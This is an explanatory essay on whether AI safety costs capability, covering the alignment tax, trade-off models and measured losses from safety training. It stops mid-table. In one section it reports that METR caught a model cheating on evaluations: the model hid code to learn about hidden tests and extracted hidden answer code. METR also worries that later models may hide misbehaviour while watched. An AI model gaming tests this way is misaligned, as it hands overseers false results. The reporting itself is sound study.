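# Does safety cost capability in AI development?

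## What it means for safety to cost capability

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have limited chips, staff and time to divide between making their large AI models more capable and making them safer. Researchers disagree about whether safety comes at the expense of capability. Some hold that every chip or working hour that goes to safety is lost to capability. Others think developers waste so much that better processes would give them more of both, and still others point to safety work that has made models more useful. The answer matters for policy because competition alone explains why developers skimp on safety if it greatly reduces capability, but not if much safety work reduces capability only a little.

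Part of the disagreement comes from loose use of the word "capability". It means how well a system does the tasks people give it, as measured by tests or by work done, and it often isn't a single quantity. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (beren, 2023) argues that a developer can constrain some aspects of capability and leave others alone. A language model fresh from its first training on masses of text can continue that text in almost any direction, which is of little use to a business. Further training narrows what the model writes, and customers pay for the narrowed version. Similarly, a system that could plan billions of years ahead would technically be more capable than one that plans for next week, but nobody today would pay for the difference, so a developer would lose almost nothing by removing it. The argument is weaker where a dangerous skill is also valuable, such as finding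 flaws in software, which helps both attackers and defenders.

A safety measure is anything a developer does to lower the chance or size of harm from its systems. This definition is deliberately wide, and includes training a model to refuse requests for weapons designs, checking each answer with a filter, testing before release, securing the servers that hold the model, and delaying release by three months. The loss of capability found for one of these measures is a poor guide to the loss from another.

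Cost here means opportunity cost, the best alternative use that a developer gives up when it spends a resource. If an engineer spends a week attacking a model to find its weak points, the opportunity cost is whatever she would otherwise have done that week. Her salary is the same either way, but the cost in capability may be large if she would have improved the training data, and is close to zero if she would have been waiting for a free slot on the company's chips.

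### A worked frontier

Economists have a standard picture for choices like this, the production frontier. It is the set of best attainable combinations of two goods for given resources and knowledge. Let C stand for capability and S for safety, on invented scales from 0 to 100, and suppose that the frontier is

S = √(100² − C²)

which is a quarter circle. The numbers are made up, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

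A laboratory at C = 80 and S = 60 is on the frontier. To raise its safety to 70, it must reduce capability to 71.4, a loss of 8.6 points. People who say that safety costs capability have this kind of move along the frontier in mind. The size of the loss depends heavily on the starting point. Raising S from 0 to 10 lowers capability from 100 to 99.5, while raising it from 90 to 100 lowers capability from 43.6 to 0.

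Each further gain in safety requires giving up more capability than the last because of the curve's assumed shape. The textbook reason for this shape is that resources are specialised. A producer first moves the people and machines that contribute least to the other good, and later those that contribute most. If every researcher and every chip served both purposes equally well, the frontier would be closer to a straight line, and each gain in safety would require giving up about the same amount of capability.

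A laboratory at C = 70 and S = 50 is inside the frontier. With the same resources and knowledge, it could reach S = 71.4 at its present capability, C = 86.6 at its present safety, or improve both to C = 81.4 and S = 58.1. The gap between what a developer gets from its resources and what the frontier allows is waste, which economists also call slack or X-inefficiency. A wasteful laboratory can therefore become safer without becoming less capable, but field studies are needed to measure how much waste real firms have.

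Suppose this laboratory cuts its waste and takes the whole gain as safety, ending at C = 70 and S = 71.4. It has lost nothing compared with its own past, but it has 16.6 points less capability than if it had taken the whole gain as capability. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the change sacrificed capability, because they use different baselines. The right baseline depends on whether the laboratory could really have chosen the alternative. If it would have cut its waste anyway, it gave up the 16.6 points, but if it did so only because a safety failure forced it to, those points were never available.

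Research gives a developer another way to increase safety, because new knowledge moves the frontier outward. If the radius of the circle grows from 100 to 110, the laboratory at C = 80 can raise S from 60 to 75.5 without losing capability, or raise S to 70 and C to 84.9. But research also uses resources. If a year of research temporarily shrinks the radius to 95, a laboratory that holds S at 60 can reach only C = 73.7 that year, then C = 92.2 once the radius grows to 110.

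If a laboratory's safety improves while its capability stays the same, an outside observer cannot tell from that alone whether the laboratory cut waste or the frontier moved. The difference matters because a developer can cut a given piece of waste only once, while research can keep moving the frontier.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, derives a frontier between safety and capability within a single model. A model's internal states are long lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in a space with many dimensions. In Young's theory, safety corresponds to a direction in that space and capability to a subspace, much as a plane is a subspace of three-dimensional space. If the safety direction is drawn as an arrow of length one, the rate at which safety costs capability is the squared length of the arrow's shadow on the capability subspace. This equals cos²θ,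 where θ is the angle between the arrow and the subspace. The rate is zero at a right angle, 0.25 at 60 degrees, and 1 if the arrow lies wholly within the subspace. Young proves that the frontier is attainable, assuming that models represent such properties linearly, as directions in the space. If that assumption holds, whether safety costs capability depends on this angle, and the answer differs for each model and each kind of safety. The theory doesn't cover staff, schedules or anything else outside the model.

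### The alignment tax

Writers on AI safety usually use the term "alignment tax" for what developers give up to make AI safe. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer. Christiano used "alignment" to mean that an AI robustly tries to do what its user wants, and he described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

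The term "alignment tax" has since widened to cover the performance a developer gives up, and the extra compute, staff or time it needs, to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one. Some writers call this the "safety tax". Christiano's original meaning was narrower. His overview slide, which he posted in *AI alignment landscape*, divides the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with the effects of AI. A reader who summarised it there for the Alignment Newsletter noted that the tax applies only to alignment, which excludes work that makes a system better at its job. The distinction matters because a developer that counts reliability testing as safety will report a higher tax than one that counts it as product quality.

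markovial and Dakara, who wrote the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on the subject, mark out the two ends of the scale. With no tax, aligning a system loses no performance, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With the maximum tax, aligning the system loses all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. They expect real cases to fall in between. The maximum tax is 100 per cent if one counts performance lost, but infinite if one counts the extra resources needed to win the performance back, since no amount would be enough.

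*Alignment tax*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, expands on Christiano's two responses to the tax. One is to pay it, by persuading individual developers to accept it or by helping groups of them coordinate to accept it together. The other is to reduce it, by speeding up work on the kinds of algorithm that people already know how to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Paying the tax means moving along the frontier, and reducing it means pushing the frontier outward. Cutting waste is different from both, and people who consider only Christiano's two responses will tend to assume that developers are already on the frontier.

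The safety tax can change as systems become more capable. People sometimes talk about alignment as a problem that can be solved, after which spending on it can stop, and sometimes as one that will always take a constant share of resources. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) covers both cases by treating the tax as a function of the technology's capability, so the tax could be low for today's models and high for their successors.

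### What developers pay with, and who bears it

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written at OpenAI in the early days of ChatGPT, separates lost performance, development expense and delayed release. It helps to split these further, into lower test scores, extra compute, extra staff, lost time and refused requests, because different people bear each one.

When a safer model scores lower on tests, its users get worse answers, and the developer suffers too if those users can leave. Leike thought that in a competitive market even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive, since business customers can switch models cheaply. He also proposed converting lost scores into money by measuring how much extra computation the safer model needs when answering to regain the old score. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it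 needs the best of four on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent. That figure is right only if the four answers come on top of a first attempt. Counting only the three additional answers would give 30 per cent, so a small difference in counting can change a published figure by a quarter.

Compute also goes into safety training and into safeguards that run alongside every answer. The developer pays for this compute and passes on as much of the cost as the market allows. The developer and its investors also pay the staff and the people who rate the model's answers. For InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model with further training to follow instructions, Leike made a "pretty rough" guess that the whole alignment effort cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. He added that most of this cost did not depend on the size of the model. This implies that the share should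 shrink as models grow, although he also expected developers to put larger teams on larger models, which would raise the cost.

Time spent on alignment can lose the developer sales and keep customers waiting. OpenAI's alignment pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI had data and code to reuse, and the pipeline took about three months. He warned against assuming that the time would keep falling, because more capable models will at some point need different techniques.

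When safety restrictions block harmless requests, the product becomes less useful to the people making them. This loss is the easiest to overlook, and tests of general knowledge or mathematics don't measure it. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses, while its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted. Leike points out that this is only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways.

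A safety measure can be a small burden in one respect and a large one in another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates approaches to safe AI on performance, cost and date. It rates training advanced systems to hold human values as very good on performance, fairly good on cost and poor on date, because this approach would probably take longer to get right. These ratings are impressions rather than measurements, but they show why a claim such as "the alignment tax of X is 5 per cent" needs to specify the kind of burden. It also needs to specify what the percentage is a share of. In an example of Leike's, alignment work that would cost 1 per cent of a new system's development carries a tax of 1,000 per cent, which brings the total for that work to only 11 per cent of the development cost.

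### Four meanings of "without cost"

People who say that a safety measure comes without cost can mean at least four things.

People who say a safety measure costs nothing can mean that it takes no resources anyone would have used for something else. Taken literally, this is almost never true, since even changing a setting takes someone a minute. In practice, they mean that the cost is too small to measure, so the claim is only as reliable as the measurement.

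The capability cost of safety can be recovered later. The laboratory that gave up 6.3 points of capability for a year of research gained 12.2 afterwards, but it could not be sure of that return when it began. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* describes why developers hesitate at this point. They see a faster rival and the chance that the precautions will prove unnecessary. The precautions seem like a small sacrifice only after a public embarrassment.

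A safety measure can cost the developer nothing because the burden falls on someone else. A crude filter may add almost nothing to a company's expenses while it turns away thousands of people with innocent questions. A developer can also save money by skipping a measure and leave the public with the risk.

Finally, "without cost" can mean a net gain, called a negative alignment tax, where the safety measure makes the system more capable or cheaper. The wiki entry by markovial and Dakara treats zero tax as the best case, which *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) disputes. Wiktionary quotes a similar hope from *Safety without alignment* (2023), in which Kornai and colleagues promise a "safety dividend" instead of a tax. A laboratory on the frontier cannot get this gain, because on the frontier, by definition, more safety always means less capability. A negative tax is therefore possible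 only if the laboratory was wasting resources or has gained new knowledge.

A safety measure that improves capability, and so has a negative tax, can still have an opportunity cost. Suppose a team spends a month on a safety measure that also raises a model's test score by 2 points, when it could have raised the score by 5 points by working on capability alone. The score is 2 points higher than before, but 3 points lower than it would have been with the best other use of the month.

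## Arguments that safety must cost capability

A developer that wastes resources can become safer without losing capability. Some people still argue that safety must cost capability, either as a matter of logic or because of choices that every AI project faces. If they are right, researchers can only measure how large the cost is.

### The constraint argument

Suppose a developer wants a system that earns as much as possible by trading shares, and can choose among all the designs it knows how to build. Some of these designs are safe. According to the constraint argument, the best safe design cannot earn more than the best design overall. The argument has three premises:

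1. Every safe design is also one of the designs that the developer could choose.
2. The developer finds and builds the best design among those it is choosing from.
3. The developer measures success the same way in both cases, and safety isn't part of the measure.

If U(d) is the success of design d, the conclusion is

max U(d) over safe designs ≤ max U(d) over all designs

Safe designs are a subset of all possible designs, so the most capable design overall must be at least as capable as the most capable safe design.

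A safety requirement limits which designs a developer can choose, so it cannot raise the best attainable result, but it may or may not lower it. Suppose the developer knows two safe designs, which earn 50 and 70, and two unsafe ones, which earn 60 and 100. Requiring safety then lowers the best result from 100 to 70. If the design that earns 100 were safe, the requirement would not lower the best result.

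Showing that safety reduces capability requires the stronger claim that for almost any goal, and almost any system that achieves it safely, some unsafe system achieves more. This is plausible because a system that may do anything has options that a safe one lacks, such as trading on stolen information, and some of them will probably improve its results. But a rule against breaking into servers reduces a trading program's profits only once the program is skilled enough to gain from breaking in.

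The first premise is hard to dispute as long as the list of designs stays the same. If safety researchers discover a new safe design that earns 110, the developer ends up better off than before. The inequality still holds, because the new design is now on both lists, but it compares the developer's options at one moment and does not measure what the research was worth.

The second premise is much less realistic. A developer running the unsafe design that earns 60 can gain both safety and money by switching to the safe design that earns 70. The inequality compares two maxima, so it implies nothing about a developer that is at neither.

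### How far training falls short of the optimum

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, tested whether common training methods reach the best possible result on a safety task. In this kind of training, a second model gives each answer a score, called the reward, for how safe it is. Training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, but penalises it for drifting away from its original behaviour. The measure of drift is the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as they differ. Researchers use it as a rough stand-in for lost capability, since a model that has changed little has presumably kept its skills. The training tries to maximise

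average reward − λ × drift

where λ sets how heavily drift counts. The best possible model has a known form. One multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

For example, suppose a model gives a safe answer half the time, and the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. With λ = 1, the best possible trained model answers safely 73.1 per cent of the time, with a drift of 0.111. With λ = 0.5, it answers safely 88.1 per cent of the time, with a drift of 0.328. The improvement in safety over the original model is about two thirds larger in the second case, but the drift is about three times as large. Even with perfect training, then, each further gain in safety requires more drift than an equal gain before it.

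Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the largest possible gain in reward is exactly λ times the sum of two drifts, one measured from the trained model to the original and the other in reverse. In the example with λ = 1, the drifts are 0.111 and 0.120, which add up to the gain of 0.231. They also show how to estimate the largest possible gain before any training, using only the original model's answers.

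They then compared this limit with what three methods achieved on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, using prompts that tend to draw out harmful answers. PPO and GRPO, two widely used training methods, stayed well below the limit at every level of drift tested, even though the researchers tried many settings and reported the best run. Best-of-N is a simpler method that doesn't change the model. It generates N answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest reward, and it came close to the limit throughout.

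A developer that uses PPO or GRPO could therefore, in principle, get more safety for the same drift. This is good evidence against assuming that developers are already at their optimum, though it comes from one small model, and drift is only a proxy for capability. Best-of-N also reduces drift partly by using more computation. The researchers generated up to 10,000 answers per question, which no company could afford to do for every customer.

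### When safety is part of the task

The third premise of the constraint argument, that safety isn't part of the measure of success, is false for many ordinary tasks. If someone asks a system to tidy up a database and it deletes the customer records, it has done the job badly as well as unsafely. *Alignment and capabilities* argues that if an aligned system is one that does what its user intends, and the user of a chess program intends it to win, then a program that wins more often is better aligned. A reply to it uses "alignment" in a stricter sense, for methods that keep working after AI becomes much more capable than people, and winning more chess games is no evidence that a method will do that.

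An evaluation by METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, shows how much depends on the definition of the task. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

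The model's time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. So if the task is simply to pass the test, a ban on cheating appears to reduce the model's capability by about 96 per cent. But a customer who needs working software gains nothing from a program that passes by reading the answers, so the ban doesn't make the model less useful to that customer.

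Neither figure is the time horizon of a model that doesn't cheat, because such a model would make those attempts honestly and some would succeed. METR also calculated the time horizon without the attempts that involved cheating and got 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. It doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

This reply to the constraint argument works best for safety that protects the user. A company that buys a coding system wants it to leave the company's files intact, so that kind of safety is already part of the job. The same company may not care whether the system would help a stranger make a weapon. When the harm falls on outsiders, safety is usually an extra condition, and the constraint argument is stronger.

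### Byrnes on trade-off settings

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has an argument that doesn't assume anyone builds the best possible system. He thinks that every proposal for safe AI leaves its developer with "dials", settings with a safer but less capable end and a more capable but less safe one. He gives four examples:

- **Testing before release.** More testing catches more problems, but the people, money and computers it needs cannot also go into the next model.
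- **Human approval.** A system that waits for people to understand and approve its plans is safer, but slower. It also cannot carry out good plans that nobody understands.
- **Resources.** Access to the internet, money and extra computers lets a system do more, and also lets a mistake spread faster.
- **Laws and customs.** A system that follows them very cautiously does less harm, but passes up some unusual actions that would have been very good.

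Byrnes was arguing against people who reject a safety proposal as soon as they find such a dial in it. If every proposal has one, finding it is no reason to reject any of them, and the useful question is how large the tradeoff is. He would reject a proposal only if an unsafe system could do things that the safe one could never do, even with unlimited extra time and money, and if this left the safe system too weak to help with research on making much more powerful AI safe.

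Byrnes's four examples cannot prove a claim about every possible proposal, but they are choices that arise whatever technical approach a developer takes. A developer could escape the choice about testing only if everyone agreed that more testing was pointless. They might agree because no test could catch the problem, for instance if the system behaves well whenever it is being watched, but the developer would then still face a trade-off in deciding whether to release it. Or they might agree because they are certain that the system is safe, which seems very unlikely for a powerful new system. So Byrnes is probably right that such trade-offs will always exist.

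A commenter on Byrnes's essay disagreed with his view that the less capability developers must give up for safety, the better. The commenter argued that competing developers will be tempted to choose less safe settings even if the safer ones give up only a modest amount of capability, and thought it mattered more whether outsiders could check a developer's setting and enforce a safe one. Byrnes agreed that this matters and added it to his essay, but he maintained that the size of the loss matters too. He argued that even under the same enforcement, more people comply with a tax of 0.1 per cent than with one of 80 per cent, because evasion has its own drawbacks.

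### Settings that cost little at the margin

A safety setting, such as the amount of testing, can reduce capability only slightly at the level a developer has chosen. Byrnes himself says that some testing improves capability because it shows the team what is going wrong, and that the trade-off begins only when the team tests more than is best for capability.

Suppose that t weeks of testing change the usefulness of a product by

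V = 12√t − 3t

where the first term stands for the faults that testing finds and the second for the delay. The numbers are invented. V is 9 after one week and reaches its highest value, 12, after four. A developer that stops after one week could test for three more and end up with a product that is both safer and more useful. A fifth week lowers V by only 0.17, while a sixteenth lowers it by 1.48. The fifth week is cheap because the curve is nearly flat around its top, and the same holds for any smooth curve with a peak. The first steps beyond what a developer would choose for capability alone are therefore nearly free, as they were on the quarter-circle frontier.

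The marginal tradeoff also matters when developers choose between safety measures. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness, and so compares the safety each measure adds with the usefulness it takes away. Such a developer may sensibly refuse a sixteenth week of testing and spend the effort on something else.

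Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, asks its user to approve most actions by default, but users can change this setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. On its face, this looks like people giving up safety for speed as they get used to the product.

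But the experienced users also interrupted the system more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic thinks these users had moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures fit the idea that less approval can go with better work, but they don't show that less approval caused the improvement, since the model and the product were also getting better. Anthropic also didn't measure whether the newer style of supervision was as safe as the older one.

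Too many approval requests may even make a system less safe. In its account of sandboxing for Claude Code, Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. Sandboxing sets boundaries in advance and lets the system work freely inside them. Anthropic says this greatly reduced approval requests and improved safety, though it is describing its own product. If it is right, a developer that asks for approval at every step makes its system both less safe and less capable.

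*Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* suggests keeping very costly, very safe systems for the small share of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If using these systems makes an action 100 times as expensive, and 0.1 per cent of actions use them, total cost rises by only about 10 per cent.

This result depends heavily on how many actions need the treatment. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions its models took for business customers and other developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If all of these needed treatment that cost 100 times as much as usual, total cost would rise by 79 per cent, but if the treatment cost only ten times as much, the rise would be 7 per cent. Most irreversible actions are harmless, so the share that needs special care may be much smaller. The harder problem is recognising the dangerous actions in advance, because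 any that the developer misses are handled like ordinary ones. The essay acknowledges that the idea also fails if danger is spread thinly over many tasks.

### Whether the price rises with capability

In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt draws a curve showing the safety investment needed to avert the risk at each level of capability. He measures both safety and capability by the resources put into them, such as dollars or months of researchers' time. The safety tax, which varies with capability, is the required safety investment divided by the investment in capability.

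For some problems, the effort required levels off once people have found a solution. Engineers can protect messages from noise with error-correcting codes, which add a little extra data to each message but need no new breakthrough each time networks grow. In computer security, however, every advance in computing gives attackers new openings, so defenders have to keep working. Many problems combine the two, requiring a large effort at first and a smaller effort indefinitely.

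To see what the shape of the curve means for a developer, take two invented functions. Here C is the total a developer has spent on capability so far, and S is the total it needs to have spent on safety, both in millions of dollars. In the steady function, safety always needs a tenth as much as capability:

S = 0.1C

The steep function starts lower, climbs quickly over a short range, and then stays flat because the developer has solved the problem:

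S = 0.02C, up to C = 100

S = 2 + 2.9(C − 100), from C = 100 to C = 120

S = 60, beyond C = 120

Suppose a developer spends $20 million a year on capability and has a fixed safety budget of $2 million a year.

| Year | Spent on capability ($m) | Spent on safety ($m) | Needed, steady function ($m) | Needed, steep function ($m) | Safety tax, steep function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 2% |
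| 5 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2% |
| 6 | 120 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 50% |
| 15 | 300 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 20% |
| 30 | 600 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 10% |

Under the steady function, the developer always spends exactly enough on safety, as long as it keeps the two budgets in proportion. If it doubles its capability spending to $40 million a year without changing its safety budget, the safety budget falls short by $2 million every year.

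Under the steep function, the same budget is more than enough for five years. At the end of year 5, the developer has spent five times as much on safety as it needs. About seven weeks later, when C reaches 102.9, it has spent too little, and by the end of year 6 it is $48 million short. If it keeps the same budgets, it doesn't catch up until year 30. If it instead slows capability work and moves money to safety so that it never falls short, it reaches C = 120 about 2.2 years late. Both functions require the same $60 million of safety spending by the time C is 600, so the average tax over the whole period is almost no help in predicting the shortfall in year 6.

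The developer could prepare by spending $10 million a year on safety from the start. For five years this would look absurdly cautious, and a competitor that spent less would seem just as safe. This approach also works only if the developer can do the safety work in advance. Cotton-Barratt notes that some safety work may become possible only after systems reach a certain level of capability, in which case money saved early would help but the work would still take time.

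*Safety tax functions* gives a general reason to expect the safety tax to peak partway through a technology's development. A weak technology needs little safety work. Once people have learned everything important about a mature technology, they only have to fund the safety measures themselves. In between, they have to fund research as well. Cotton-Barratt thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate to pay the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and how high the tax stays afterwards. For AI, he expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately more intelligent than people, and he thinks particular advances could change the trade-offs unusually quickly.

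This account is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it by measurement. If researchers finish the safety work before they work out how to make the technology efficient, the tax may never peak above its final level. There is also no sharp line between safe and unsafe spending. In the invented example, $60 million might keep the chance of disaster below 1 per cent and $30 million below 5 per cent. A developer with $30 million would then be taking a larger risk instead of failing outright. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk, and expects the curves to lie far apart for AI because people know so little about how hard the problem is.

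METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives some support to the idea that more capable models could need more expensive safety checks, even if they are no more dangerous. METR found the model's misbehaviour fairly easy to see, and took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI could also catch something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, because the models may have learned to hide it. Ruling that out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in an ordinary test before release. METR didn't estimate what the extra checks would cost.

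Models that divide a budget between safety and capability also assume part of what people are arguing about. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which models competition between developers, treats money spent on safety as money not spent on performance. Real spending can serve both, as *The case for a negative alignment tax* emphasises. Waste also affects Cotton-Barratt's curves, because they measure safety by what it costs to produce. If the $60 million in the steep function is what an efficient developer needs, one that wastes half of its safety spending needs $120 million. Cutting that waste would halve that developer's peak, even if the problem stayed just as hard.

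## How much performance safety training costs a model

Safety training is one of the easier safety measures to put a price on, because researchers can test a model, train it to refuse harmful requests, and then test it again. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the loss as

performance loss = score before safety training − score after it

where the scores come from tests of general skills such as mathematics, following instructions and factual knowledge. A negative result means that the model improved.

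The same loss can look small or large depending on how one states it. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, gave extra safety training to Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one, in this case the safer one, more likely. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell from 63.8 to 57.8, a loss of 6 points, or 9 per cent of its original score. But guessing among the four options would score 25, so the model lost 15 per cent of its advantage over guessing.

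The same training lowered the MMLU score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a similar model from Alibaba, by only 0.4 points, but it did not make the model safer. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the model gave harmful answers to 18.3 per cent of them, up from 13.8 per cent. A small loss of capability is only a good result if the model also becomes safer, so both figures are needed to judge the training.

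Both models had also learned to refuse many harmful requests before the experiment began. Llama gave harmful answers to only 1.4 per cent of the requests in another collection, AdvBench. Experiments like this one therefore measure how much performance a model loses in a further round of safety training, which may differ from how much it loses in the first.

### Why training for one aim damages another

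Training changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The model uses the same parameters for many tasks, so training it to refuse more often can also affect how it does arithmetic.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and a step of safety training would lower the first by 3 and raise the second by 4. Suppose the model's mathematical ability depends only on the first parameter and gets worse when it falls. The full step then makes the model safer but worse at mathematics. If the developer changes only the second parameter, the model's mathematical ability stays the same, and the step still makes 64 per cent as much progress on safety (4² = 16, against 3² + 4² = 25). Further steps of the same kind may make up the difference.

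Developers usually train a model in stages, and each stage can overwrite what the model learned in earlier ones. Computer scientists call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens with many kinds of training, not just safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues think it explains part of the performance loss. They name other possible causes, including badly chosen examples, poor training settings and tests whose results are sensitive to small changes.

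### From InstructGPT to reasoning models

OpenAI trained InstructGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Young (2026) notes in *What Is the Alignment Tax?* that the 2022 InstructGPT paper reported "minimal regressions" on language tests. OpenAI limited these regressions by mixing in some of the text prediction used in the model's original training, which required extra computation.

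Lin and colleagues compared several remedies in 2024 and, according to Young, got the best trade-off from model averaging, which sets each parameter somewhere between its values before and after safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues later tried it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Safety training had lowered the model's score by 7.0 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and averaging recovered 4.4 of them. But safety training had also raised the model's score on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, from 44.8 to 90.5, and averaging lowered it to 66.7. Averaging restored a little over 60 per cent of the IFEval loss but removed about half of the safety gain, so in this case it mostly traded safety for performance.

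Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before answering. According to Young, Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that safety training damaged these models' reasoning more than their other skills. In more recent tests, the loss varied with the method. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied several existing safety methods to small reasoning models that had learned from the answers of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Before safety training, the model with 14 billion parameters averaged 73.3 across five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Its average fell to 68.7 with STAR-1 and 64.4 with Alpha-Align, but only to 72.5 with GRPO.

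Alpha-Align's largest loss was on MMLU, a knowledge test, where its score fell from 67.7 to 51.1. Its score on a test of 500 mathematics problems fell only from 94.0 to 90.8. Safety training can therefore damage knowledge more than mathematical reasoning, and the size of the loss can differ tenfold between methods.

### A geometric account of the trade-off

Young's geometric theory gives conditions under which safety training must cost capability. It treats the training as a push on the model's internal states, and the penalty for drift limits the push to a length B. Let α be the angle between the direction that raises safety and the direction that raises a particular capability. If the push changes that capability by ΔC, the largest possible gain in safety is

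ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

With B = 1, the formula gives the following results.

| Angle α | Largest safety gain with capability unchanged | Largest safety gain of all | Change in capability at that point | Largest equal gain in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.87 | 1 | +0.50 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.87 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

When the directions that most improve safety and capability are 60 degrees apart, the change that most improves safety also raises capability. When they are 90 degrees apart, that change doesn't affect capability, but it uses the full amount of change allowed, so a developer that wants equal gains in both can get only 0.71 of the maximum gain in each.

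At 120 degrees, a developer can raise safety by 0.87 without losing any capability. Gaining the remaining 0.13 lowers capability by 0.5, with each further loss adding less safety. The first 0.1 of lost capability raises the safety gain from 0.87 to 0.91, while the last 0.1 adds less than 0.01.

Young misreads the formula at small angles. At an angle of zero, the formula becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, but the paper describes this case as an unavoidable trade-off and as the hard problem of alignment. The one-for-one trade-off comes at 180 degrees, where ΔS = −ΔC. Young's reading would be right if the capability arrow pointed towards lower capability, but the paper defines it as the direction in which the capability score rises fastest.

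The tax rate that Young derives from the angle, cos²α, doesn't show whether safety training helps or harms a capability, because squaring removes the minus sign. The rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, for example. But developers can use it to calculate how much safety they give up by requiring that capability not change at all. With a rate of 0.25, the largest safety gain falls from 1 to √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87.

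Young also predicts that part of the tax rate shrinks as models get larger, because some of the overlap between safety and capability arises only from fitting many skills into a limited number of dimensions. If 100 unrelated skills point in random directions, they add about 100/d to the tax rate, where d is the number of dimensions. This is 0.024 for a model with 4,096 dimensions and 0.012 for one with 8,192.

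Other overlap comes from the subject itself and would remain in a model of any size. Persuasive and manipulative writing, for example, both require imagining what readers believe and which arguments will move them. Researchers could separate the two kinds of overlap by measuring the loss on each task across models of several sizes. Young proposes this test but reports no experiments. The theory also covers only small changes to a model and its average behaviour, not its resistance to determined attackers.

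### Training methods that protect general skills

Three recent methods build on the idea in the two-parameter example. They estimate which changes to a model would affect its general skills, and prevent safety training from making some or all of those changes.

Niu and colleagues use null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO). They gave the model 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code, and recorded the inputs to its internal layers. The method requires ΔK = 0, where K is the recorded inputs to a layer and Δ is the change that safety training makes to the layer's parameters, W. Then (W + Δ)K = WK, so the layer's output for those inputs stays the same. In practice the match is approximate, because the researchers also allow changes in directions in which the recorded inputs have very small components.

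Sun, Zhang and colleagues modify the training steps instead. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection (OGPSA), regularly uses a few hundred examples to calculate which parameter changes would affect helpfulness and truthfulness. It then removes those changes from each step of safety training.

SAVeR² removes part of a safety step only if that part would make the model worse at reasoning. This is a sensible refinement, because NSPO and OGPSA also block changes that would have improved capability. In the 60-degree example, blocking every change to capability would give a safety gain of 0.87 and no capability gain, while leaving the step intact would give a safety gain of 1 and a capability gain of 0.5.

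The table shows average scores on general tests. The teams used different tests, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The averages for NSPO and OGPSA are simple means of the published scores. "Ordinary training" means DPO in the first two rows, imitation of example answers followed by DPO in the next two, and GRPO in the rest.

| Study and method | Starting model | Before | After ordinary training | After protected training |
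|---|---|---|---|---|
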